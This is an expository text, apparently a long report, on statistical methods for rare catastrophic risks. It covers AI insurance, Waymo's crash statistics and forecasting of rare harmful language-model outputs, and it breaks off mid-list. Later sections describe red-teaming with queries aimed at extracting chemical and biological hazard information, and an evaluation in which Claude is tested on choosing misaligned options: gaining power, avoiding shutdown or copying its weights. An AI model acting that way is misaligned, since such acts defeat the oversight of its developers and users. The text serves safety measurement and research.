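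In *Understanding AI risk* (2026), Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, examined whether AI losses are insurable. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he compared four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits, in which reported cases grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year. At those rates, the number of cases would grow 3.7-fold to 11-fold in five years. Eling warns that the growth rates are not actuarial estimates of losses, because they also reflect reporting habits, wider use of AI and changes in what the databases cover. An insurer cannot infer from them whether the risk per use is rising or falling, or how much an incident costs.

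He considers some losses manageable, including operational errors with clear causes and limited costs, certain liability claims, and cyber incidents that involve AI. He thinks it is much harder to insure failures that hit many organisations at once, losses for which responsibility is unclear, and extreme scenarios with little history. He advises insurers to define cover narrowly, set conservative limits, and base prices on scenarios. This is sensible when the tail is unknown, but it means that someone other than the insurer bears the catastrophic part of the risk.

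*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI threats by whether policies cover them expressly, cover them silently or exclude them. Silent cover arises when an ordinary policy does not mention AI, so the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced. Insurers have started to write exclusions for AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that counted 2,369 generative AI exclusions in state filings for general liability policies, across 49 states, by mid-2026. An insurer can file an exclusion without adding it to a customer's policy, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited.

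Some exclusions apply only to claims "for" a particular loss, while others apply to any claim "arising out of" AI-generated output, which could exclude losses with only an incidental connection to AI. Policies written for AI have gaps too. Some cover a model only if the customer has declared it and uses it for the declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain. A company that gives an AI agent more freedom during the year could lose its cover without noticing.

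Where insurers do offer cover, a limit on each payment keeps their expected loss finite, however heavy the tail. The share of the customer's expected loss that the policy covers still depends on β. Suppose losses start at $1 million, follow a power law and cannot exceed $100 billion. A policy that pays up to $500 million per incident then covers 83% of the expected loss if β = 1.2, but only 19% if β = 0.7.

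AI developers may themselves have trouble buying enough cover. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a draft registration statement for a public share offering. In its registration statement, quoted by the National Law Review, the company warns that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity or expertise to insure a catastrophic AI incident. It also warns that it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

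Companies have a legal incentive to list every serious risk in such documents, and the quoted passage gives neither a probability nor a size for the incident, so it is poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely. The passage is better evidence about who would pay for one, since a loss beyond the insurers' limits would fall on the developer until its money ran out, and then on its customers, the victims or the state.

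## Driverless cars: what few or no deaths can show

An insurer with no claims to study can still learn something from the exposure, if someone has recorded it. Driverless taxis have unusually good exposure records. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes the distance its cars travel with no human at the wheel, which reached 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It takes its crash counts from reports that the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, requires by law (a later section compares such reports with media coverage). Two crashes in those miles were fatal.

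### The rule of three

Suppose each of n independent trials produces an event with probability p. The chance of no event at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which an empty record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is ln 20, or 2.996, rounded up. A Poisson count gives the same answer, as in the earlier calculation of how long a peace must last. A record with no events therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, any rate that would have produced three or more events on average.

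*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this to road deaths. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet now covers about 50 million miles a quarter.

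The 275 million miles are a minimum, because even a very safe fleet will probably be involved in a death eventually, and each death raises the number of miles required.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A fleet 80% safer than human drivers would have 0.6 deaths on average in 275 million miles, and would fail the zero-death test 45% of the time. If it drove 578 million miles and the test allowed up to two deaths, it would pass 87% of the time.

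For smaller improvements the distances become enormous. To detect that a true rate λ₁ is below the human rate λ₀, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success, Kalra and Paddock use

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁))²

A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles to show it, and a fleet 5% safer would need 215 billion. Estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% takes 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. The formulas behind these figures use a normal approximation that requires about 30 deaths or more, so they do not apply to a fleet with two or three deaths.

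### What Waymo's miles support

The published differences and percentages imply the following counts. The last row uses the national death rate because Waymo gives no separate comparison for deaths.

| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Death | about 3 | 2 |

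The mileage clearly supports the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. The human injury figure is adjusted for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. The 95% upper bound on three events is 7.8, which is 87% below 58.

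The record does not support a claim about deaths, and Waymo does not make one because it considers its mileage too small. With two fatal crashes, a 90% interval for the rate runs from 0.13 to 2.3 per 100 million miles, so the rate for Waymo's cars could be anywhere from an eighth of the 2013 average to twice that average.

The comparison is also rough. The 1.09 counts deaths, whereas Waymo's rates count its own vehicles in crashes, and a single crash often involves several vehicles. The national figure includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison excludes. It also includes old cars, and Koopman points out in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that cars as new as Waymo's are much safer than the average car on the road. The benchmark also varies, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4.

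Waymo seems not to have been at fault in any of the deaths. According to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, human drivers hit both Waymos from behind, one in standstill traffic and the other as it slowed to turn into a parking lot. If only at-fault deaths count, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human figure. But the human figure also includes deaths in crashes that the driver did not cause, so a fair comparison would need a lower benchmark and more miles.

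A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* reports that an SUV struck a pedestrian, who then hit a Waymo that had slowed to about 5 miles per hour. The crash happened after the period and outside the five areas covered by the 271.3 million miles, so counting this death would also require adding the miles driven later and elsewhere.

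Independent work supports the result for injuries. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and trivial incidents, then judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims. These results do not extend to other companies, which do not publish their driverless mileage.

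Advocates on either side can claim more than these numbers support. Miller (2026) quotes, and rejects, a claim in a report by Impact NYC that Waymo has a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's for-hire cars. Waymo has had only three such crashes in 271 million miles. For its rate to be significantly higher, New York's for-hire cars would need to have fewer than one in about 440 million miles, which is some 90 times better than the human benchmark in Waymo's cities. The claim is wrong unless the report counts serious crashes very differently.

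Three of the five areas have had no serious crash, and Waymo's chart shows each as a 100% reduction. The rule of three distinguishes them by setting a tighter upper limit on the crash rate in areas where more miles have been driven.

| Area | Miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at that rate | Upper bound, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | about 1 in 20,000 | 30% |
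| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 2.8% | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% | 158% |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence of a large reduction, and the Austin record is evidence of some reduction. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had an empty record about one time in seven.

### How much the prior matters

The 95% in these bounds is how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that a particular fleet is safe. Calculating that probability requires a prior distribution for the rate, which describes what we believed before seeing the record.

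The usual choice is a gamma distribution with shape a and b miles, whose mean is a/b. If x events then occur in n miles and the count is Poisson, the updated distribution is again gamma, with shape a + x and n + b miles. Its mean is

(a + x)/(b + n)

The prior therefore acts like an earlier record of a events in b miles. When x = 0, all the events in the numerator come from the prior. If b is tiny, the 95% upper bound is 3/n with a = 1 (the same as the rule of three), 1.9/n with a = 0.5, and 0.58/n with a = 0.1, though all three priors could be called "uninformative".

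The table uses three priors with the same mean, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and updates each on 275 million miles.

| Prior shape a | Mean rate per 100 million miles after no deaths | After two deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The highest estimate across the priors is 24 times the lowest after no deaths, but only 1.4 times after two. Anyone who quotes a Bayesian estimate from a record with no events should therefore show what other reasonable priors would give.

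Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, propose conservative Bayesian inference, which avoids the need to choose a full prior. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as a probability c that the rate is no higher than an engineering target ε. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in safety.

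For an empty record the least favourable prior is easy to find. It puts all of the probability c at ε, the worst rate that meets the target, and the remaining 1 − c just above the rate r that the assessor wants to rule out, where an empty record is easiest to explain. The confidence that the true rate is at most r is then

c e^(−εn) / (c e^(−εn) + (1 − c) e^(−rn))

Let r be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let the target be ten times safer. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the target needs 76 million death-free miles to be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than r. One who is 50% sure needs 300 million, more than the rule of three requires. One who is 95% sure needs no miles, so the case for safety rests entirely on whatever justified the 95%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds that prior knowledge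 helps a lot only if the car's design justifies strong confidence in its safety before road testing.

After even one death, the method can give zero confidence, because the least favourable prior can put the probability c on a death rate of exactly zero, which the death rules out. To avoid this, the assessor has to add a lower limit on the death rate that any car could achieve.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had already explained in 1993 why testing alone cannot justify very strong claims. With the prior that reproduces the rule of three, after n miles without an event, the chance of no event in the next m miles is n/(n + m). A fleet that has driven 275 million miles without an event has a 50% chance of driving another 275 million without one, and a 9% chance of driving another 2.75 billion. Littlewood and Strigini were writing about software for civil aircraft, where the target is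 around one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing to that standard would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. As *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) restates the argument, confidence at this level must come partly from sources other than observed safe operation.

### When all the miles share one rate

The rule of three assumes that every mile is a separate trial at a known kind of risk. But if every car in a fleet runs the same software, an undiscovered fault in it affects all of them.

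Suppose the rate for the whole record is a single draw from a gamma distribution with dispersion parameter k, and let m be the expected number of events averaged over the possible draws. The count is then negative binomial, and the chance of no events is (1 + m/k)^(−k). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound

m = k(20^(1/k) − 1)

This approaches 3 as k grows, but it is 19 at k = 1 and about 640,000 at k = 0.2. In Los Angeles, human drivers would be expected to have 10.1 serious crashes. If driverless cars crashed at the same average rate, the chance of their having no serious crashes would be about 1 in 20,000 when k is very large and 9% when k = 1.

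The earlier bound, from the rule of three, still applies to the rate this fleet had during this period, because that rate was fixed. The larger bound is on m, the average over all the rates that could have been drawn, which is what matters for the next fleet or the next software. A record with few or no deaths may only mean that the rate drawn was unusually low. At k = 0.2, about one draw in twenty is less than 1/640,000 of the average.

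Rates that low are hard to believe, and no plausible amount of driving could test for them. If other evidence showed that the rate could not be below a tenth of the average, the chance of an empty record would be at most e^(−m/10) and the bound at most 30, for any k. The figure of 640,000 shows how little an empty record proves when we know nothing about the spread of possible rates, and is not an estimate of danger.

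Data from separate periods or fleets restore the information. If M of them have equal exposure and independently drawn rates, the probability that none has a death is (1 + m/(Mk))^(−Mk), so Mk replaces k in the formula.

| Independent periods or fleets | Bound on m, k = 1 | Bound on m, k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 640,000 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 19 |
| 25 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Luck could plausibly explain a low rate in one period, but not in twenty-five in a row. This holds only if each period draws a new rate. A thousand cars running one software release count as a single draw for any fault in that release.

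Waymo's confidence intervals assume Poisson counts, and its injury-crash rates across cities give some support for this. They range from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, and differences at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five if all five areas had the same true rate. Comparing cities gives no evidence about a fault that would appear in all of them at once. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to a different kind of dependence, in which a failure on one run changes the chance of failure on the next.

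### Minor crashes and near misses

With so few deaths, one way to estimate their reduction is to assume that deaths are a fixed fraction of injury crashes. An 82% reduction in injury crashes would then mean an 82% reduction in deaths.

The mix of crashes is too different for that. By Waymo's figures, its rate of injury crashes at intersections is 96% below the human benchmark, but its rate of rear-end injury crashes is only 48% below. Rear-end crashes make up about 17% of injury crashes for human drivers and 48% for Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types directly for this reason. The difference is greater among all reported collisions. In 41% of Waymo's, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour, and the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that the Waymo was stationary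 in 82 of this year's 186 crashes in Los Angeles County.

A better forecast treats each type separately:

expected deaths = Σ (crashes of type j) × (chance that a crash of type j is fatal)

The second factor has to come from human crashes, and it is wrong if driverless cars hit things at different speeds.

Even serious injuries may be a poor guide to deaths. At the human rates above, roughly one serious crash in 16 to 20 is fatal. At that ratio, we would expect about 0.2 deaths from Waymo's three serious crashes, and the chance of two or more would be 1% or 2%. But two of the three were probably the fatal crashes already described. The numbers are tiny and the benchmarks do not match exactly, but a plausible explanation is that careful driving prevents the crashes a car can avoid and leaves those in which someone else hits it at speed. Waymo's own simulations of fatal human crashes in Chandler,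 Arizona, fit this explanation. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, but 82% when it replaced the other driver.

Near misses provide much more data. Traffic engineers measure how close two vehicles came to colliding, in seconds, fit the generalized Pareto distribution to gaps below a threshold, and extrapolate to a gap of zero. Suppose the threshold is one second and σ is 0.2 seconds. The chance that an encounter below the threshold ends in a collision is 1 in 148 if ξ = 0, 1 in 1,024 if ξ = −0.1, and zero if ξ = −0.2. The forecast is again sensitive to ξ. It also covers only collisions that develop from ordinary close calls, and a car that fails to detect pedestrians may hit a pedestrian without having had any near misses of that kind.

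Investigating a minor crash can reveal more than counting it. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a 9-year-old crossing the street in a school zone in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the federal investigators' preliminary account. The crash counts as one pedestrian crash in the statistics, but investigators can also establish when the car detected the child and what would have happened at a slightly higher speed.

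### Old miles and new software

Every calculation so far adds up miles as if the same car had driven them all. In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defends the RAND report's conclusion but notes that its argument assumes that neither the system nor the way it is used changes.

Waymo changes both its driving system and the conditions it drives in. It pools the miles from all its software releases, arguing that dividing them would leave too few in each group and that recent miles dominate anyway. About a third of the 271.3 million miles do date from the first half of 2026. But Waymo is also preparing driverless service in new cities, expanding to more freeways and adapting its sixth-generation system to a new vehicle.

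Discarding the old miles raises the upper bound on the death rate. No fatal crash is known from the roughly 100 million miles of early 2026, so the rule of three gives a bound of 3 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 2.3 from the full record, which includes two deaths. A compromise is to count each old mile as a fraction w of a new one, which changes the updated gamma distribution to shape a + wx and b + wn miles. Engineers cannot estimate w from the data until the new release has driven a long way, so until then they have to judge how much the update changed.

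There is also a limit to what miles driven before a software update can show about the updated car. If the update has a 2% chance of introducing a fault that makes the car more dangerous than a human driver, no number of clean miles on the old release can make us more than 98% confident that the new one is at least as safe as a human driver. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites research on how much evidence from before a change can count, given some prior confidence that the changed system is free of faults.

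Zhao and colleagues tried to model the changes instead. They fitted models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, when a human test driver took over from the car. In these models, the failure rate changes as engineers repair faults. They can project steady improvement but cannot predict when a release will make the car worse.

Old releases do provide some evidence about the company's process for approving new ones. If 50 releases have gone out and none was dangerous, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on the chance that the next one is dangerous. This works only if each release drove enough miles to reveal a danger. At the human rate, a release that drives 5 million miles before its replacement would cause only 0.05 deaths on average. Even a release ten times as dangerous as a human driver would probably cause no deaths before the next update.

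## Language models: forecasting the worst query from a small test

A tester can send a language model the same query a thousand times. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, it may refuse 990 times and give a harmful answer ten times. The tester can therefore measure how likely the query is to produce a harmful answer, even if the first answer was harmless. A driverless car, by contrast, meets each situation on the road once, and the record shows only whether it crashed.

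Developers need that extra information because their tests are tiny compared with the use that follows. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful answer, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. Chat systems answer billions of queries a day, and even a failure rate of one in ten million would produce a hundred failures per billion queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to use a thousand or fewer test queries to forecast how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger set. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested its Claude models.

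### What the method forecasts

The elicitation probability p of a query is the probability that the model's answer shows a specified unwanted behaviour. A query with p = 3.6% usually gets a harmless answer, but someone who sends it 20 times has a 52% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Let Q(n) be the value of p that one query in n reaches or exceeds. This is a return level, with queries in place of years. Jones and colleagues use Q(n) to forecast three quantities.

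- Worst-query risk is the highest p among n deployment queries. The forecast is simply Q(n).
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p is above a threshold τ, such as 50%. If Q(n′) = τ, the share is 1/n′.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one unwanted answer when the model answers each of n queries once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing an unwanted answer, no single query looks dangerous, but the chance of at least one unwanted answer is 63%.

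These quantities help to estimate N, the number of incidents in the sum S from the first section, but not the incidents' sizes, because none of them measures how much harm an answer does.

### A straight line through ten scores

The method starts by converting each elicitation probability to an elicitation score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score is about −1.5 when p is 1%, 0.4 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 99%. The forecast then takes four steps.

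1. Measure p for each of m test queries and convert it to a score.
2. Sort the scores. The survival function S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ, is roughly i/m at the i-th highest score.
3. Fit a line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by least squares.
4. Find the score at which the line reaches S = 1/n, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back with p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose the one-in-100 query has a p of 1.1% and the one-in-1,000 query has a p of 3.6%. Their scores are −1.506 and −1.201, so the score rises by 0.305 each time queries become ten times rarer. The one-in-a-million query is three tenfold steps further along the line, so its score is −1.201 + 3 × 0.305 = −0.286, which converts to a p of 26%. The same line gives the behaviour frequency. It reaches a score of 0.367, which corresponds to a p of 50%, at about one query in 140 million.

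The double logarithm keeps the forecast between 0% and 100%. If we extrapolated p itself, multiplying by 3.6/1.1 at each step, p would reach 126% for the one-in-a-million query.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language summary of the research, correctly describes the relationship as a power law. The power law links −ln Q(n) to n, and in the example −ln Q(n) shrinks by 26% whenever n grows tenfold. The scores, however, have an exponential tail, because ln S falls linearly with the score. An exponential tail is the ξ = 0 case of the generalized Pareto distribution. The largest values then follow a Gumbel distribution, which is why Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method.

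They expect this shape by analogy with training. As developers train a language model for longer, the logarithm of its average loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation used. The loss is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. Choosing the most dangerous of n queries is also a kind of optimization, so −ln of the highest p might fall in the same way as n grows. This analogy makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it. The extreme value theorems allow two other types of tail, and Jones and colleagues leave testing which type fits each forecast to later work.

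The choice matters more as the forecast extends further. The table shows generalized Pareto tails with different values of ξ, all fitted through the two points of the example.

| Tail shape ξ | p of the one-in-10,000 query | One in a million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 6% | 11% | 13% |
| 0 (the straight line) | 9% | 26% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 75% | over 99.9% |

Ten scores are too few to distinguish these tails, since the standard error of ξ from ten values above a threshold is about 0.3. The three forecasts in the last column would lead to very different decisions about releasing a model, even though, as Jones and colleagues suggest, going from their tests to billions of queries takes "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot.

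### How well the forecasts did

For misuse, the researchers chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each question, all designed to get another model to reveal the answer. The researchers divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, made a forecast from each test set, and compared it with the highest p in the deployment set. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each.

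Measuring p by repeated sampling would have taken a lot of computation at this scale. In most of the tests, p was instead the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated in a single pass through the model. For behaviour frequency, p was the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it.

For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which assumes that −ln p is log-normal. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The last two rows come from a separate experiment on misaligned choices, described below.

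| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, misuse | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, misuse | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, misuse | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk for misuse were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic quotes a higher figure, 86%, for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses may not matter in practice, because some of the probabilities were as low as 10⁻⁴⁰, and confusing 10⁻³⁰ with 10⁻³⁴ would not change any decision.

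Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, the rate for an unbiased forecast. But the highest of n values exceeds Q(n) about 63% of the time, just as a century has about a 63% chance of exceeding the hundred-year level, so a forecast of exactly Q(n) would underestimate the maximum that often. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of Q(n) are therefore biased upward by more than the comparison with 50% suggests.

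Larger tests helped the Gumbel-tail method much more than the log-normal method. Going from 100 to 1,000 test queries lowered the Gumbel-tail error for worst-query risk by 0.68 and the log-normal error by 0.08. For behaviour frequency, the log-normal error rose from 3.3 to 4.0. This is probably because the log-normal fit uses the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. More data make the fit more precise for ordinary queries, but that does not help if the tail has a different shape.

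The forecasts of behaviour frequency also depend heavily on which queries happen to be in the test set. Averaging the Gumbel-tail forecasts from many random test sets halved the error, from about 0.8 to 0.4. A developer usually has only one test set, so cannot do this averaging.

The tests of aggregate risk used 1,000 queries to forecast deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 queries. Each question had a pool of only 100,000 queries, so the tests sampled deployment queries from it with replacement. For deployments of more than 100,000 queries, this slightly understates the true risk, because the sample cannot contain a query worse than the worst one in the pool.

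### Sampled answers and misaligned choices

A fixed sentence is a poor proxy for harm, because a model can give the same information in many other words. Angell, Singhal and colleagues call this proxy a limitation of the method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They estimate the probability of any harmful answer by importance sampling, which the next section covers.

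Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test with sampled answers. They sent 10,000 queries per question to Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually 100 times each, and counted the answers that contained the key word. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest p in the test set as the forecast would have given an average error of 0.47 orders of magnitude.

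A forecast is most useful when every test query is below 50% but some deployment query is above it. The method forecast a value above 50% in three quarters of these cases, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the other quarter. This figure does not measure how often the method would raise a false alarm.

In the experiment on misaligned choices, no one tried to misuse the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular job, such as sales or medical advice. The researchers then gave the model 107 two-choice questions under these prompts. One answer to each was misaligned, meaning it would increase the model's power, keep it from being shut down, or copy its weights or other important information elsewhere. Here a "query" is a system prompt combined with a question, and p is the probability that the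 model chooses the misaligned answer.

In its summary, Anthropic highlights average errors in p of 0.05 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Many of these cases were easy because a test prompt had already pushed p above 50%. When no test prompt had done so, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the Gumbel-tail method's advantage was much smaller in the cases where a developer would need a forecast. For averages over random sets of ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

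The researchers also tried using the forecasts to plan red-teaming, the deliberate search for queries that make a model misbehave, by choosing between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

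Jones and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their testing. Their test and deployment queries always came from the same source, whereas in practice attackers change tactics and users find new uses. The multiple-choice questions were synthetic, and a model's answers to them may not match what it would do in an open-ended task. The forecasts rest on only ten scores but have no uncertainty intervals, and a small test may not reach the part of the tail where the straight-line relationship holds.

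### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the forecast goes wrong. For a test of M queries and a deployment of N, they split the error in the forecast of the highest score into three main parts:

forecast − actual highest score ≈ rank noise + curvature − missing kinds

Rank noise remains even when the tail is perfectly straight, because nobody knows exactly how rare each test query's score is. Schwarzer and Niekum infer from a figure that Jones and colleagues assigned the i-th highest of M scores a survival probability of i/(M + 1). With 1,000 test queries, this assumes that one query in 1,001 would exceed the highest score. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the true rate is about one in 1,780, whereas the tenth-highest score is only about 5% rarer than assumed. The method therefore makes scores appear to rise too steeply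 with rarity, so its forecasts tend to be too high.

For a deployment ten times the size of the test, the forecast score is too high by an average of 0.79 times the slope of the tail (the rise in score when ln n rises by 1). In the worked example, a forecast of 8.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries corresponds to a typical true value of about 6.6%. This bias probably explains part of the upward bias in the original results. Assigning slightly different survival values can remove the average bias but not the random scatter.

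Curvature is the error from fitting a straight line to a tail that bends. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the highest deployment scores lie above the line and the forecast is too low. A lighter tail makes the forecast too high. This is the same uncertainty about ξ as in the table above.

The third error arises when deployment includes a rare and dangerous kind of query that the test set lacks. Suppose this kind makes up a share ε of all queries. The chance that the test contains none and the deployment at least one is

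(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

With ε at one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 queries and a deployment of a million, this chance is 90%. The deployment would contain about a hundred such queries. If each had a p of 90%, the true worst-query risk would be at least 90%, even if the test scores fit a straight line perfectly and that line forecast a very low risk. Fitting a better curve would not help, because the scores of common queries may contain no information about the rare ones.

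### When the test set is unrepresentative

The calculation above assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source and that the rare kind is missing from the test only by chance. In practice, the sources usually differ too, and the difference may be hard to detect. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources can look almost identical by standard statistical measures while their worst scores over N queries differ by any amount. Their proof adds a dangerous kind of query that makes up only 2/N of the total. This barely changes the overall distribution, but a deployment of N queries will contain about two dangerous ones.

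If queries above any given high score are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the test source, the developer can allow for the difference by making the forecast for ρN queries instead of N. In the worked example, ρ = 10 raises the forecast for a million queries from 26% to 37%. The test scores alone cannot justify a value of ρ, so the developer needs some other reason to believe it.

Small differences in wording may be enough to cause the problem. Angell and colleagues asked a model to rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to evade safeguards, and found that a rewrite could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They then used a random 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to forecast the worst-case risk for the other 70%, and the forecasts were good. But nearly every request had rewrites in both groups, so they did not test how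 well the method works when a whole kind of request is missing from the 30%.

Drawing test queries from real use, or from simulations of it, would help. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI estimates how often unwanted behaviours occur in conversations that resemble deployment, but that such direct counts lose precision when the behaviour is very rare. The paper instead uses prompts generated from an artificial distribution. Its estimated tail probabilities vary substantially with the distribution chosen, and it warns against reading them as rates in deployment.

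Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release. The highest p so far shows how close the model has come to a failure, and new queries show whether the line still fits. Continued measurement catches gradual changes in use, though a new kind of query could cause harm before anyone measures its p.

### Real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on 85,601 English prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They defined p as the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven unmodified models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, six from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and five from Google's Gemma 3 family.

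The forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true highest p was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. The smallest and largest errors were both for Gemma models, with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, and the error showed no consistent trend with model size in either family.

This is good evidence that the method can fail on natural prompts, but not that its forecasts are always too low. Each test set had only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores made up nearly a quarter of the sample and were hardly in the extreme tail. Jones and colleagues never used fewer than 100 prompts. The range from 5 to 246 also comes from choosing the worst deployment size for each model.

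In a separate analysis of a similar score on the smallest Qwen3 model, the direction of the forecast error changed with the size of the test. For deployments ten times as large as the test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. This may be because scores flatten as they approach a ceiling, but the researchers' checks could not confirm it. The direction of the error on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its direction on another, and a developer cannot correct the forecast by always raising it by the same factor.

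### Training the model to fit the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the straight-line forecast works, rather than improving the forecasting method. Their training procedure repeats three steps.

1. Take a large set of queries and split it at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment set.
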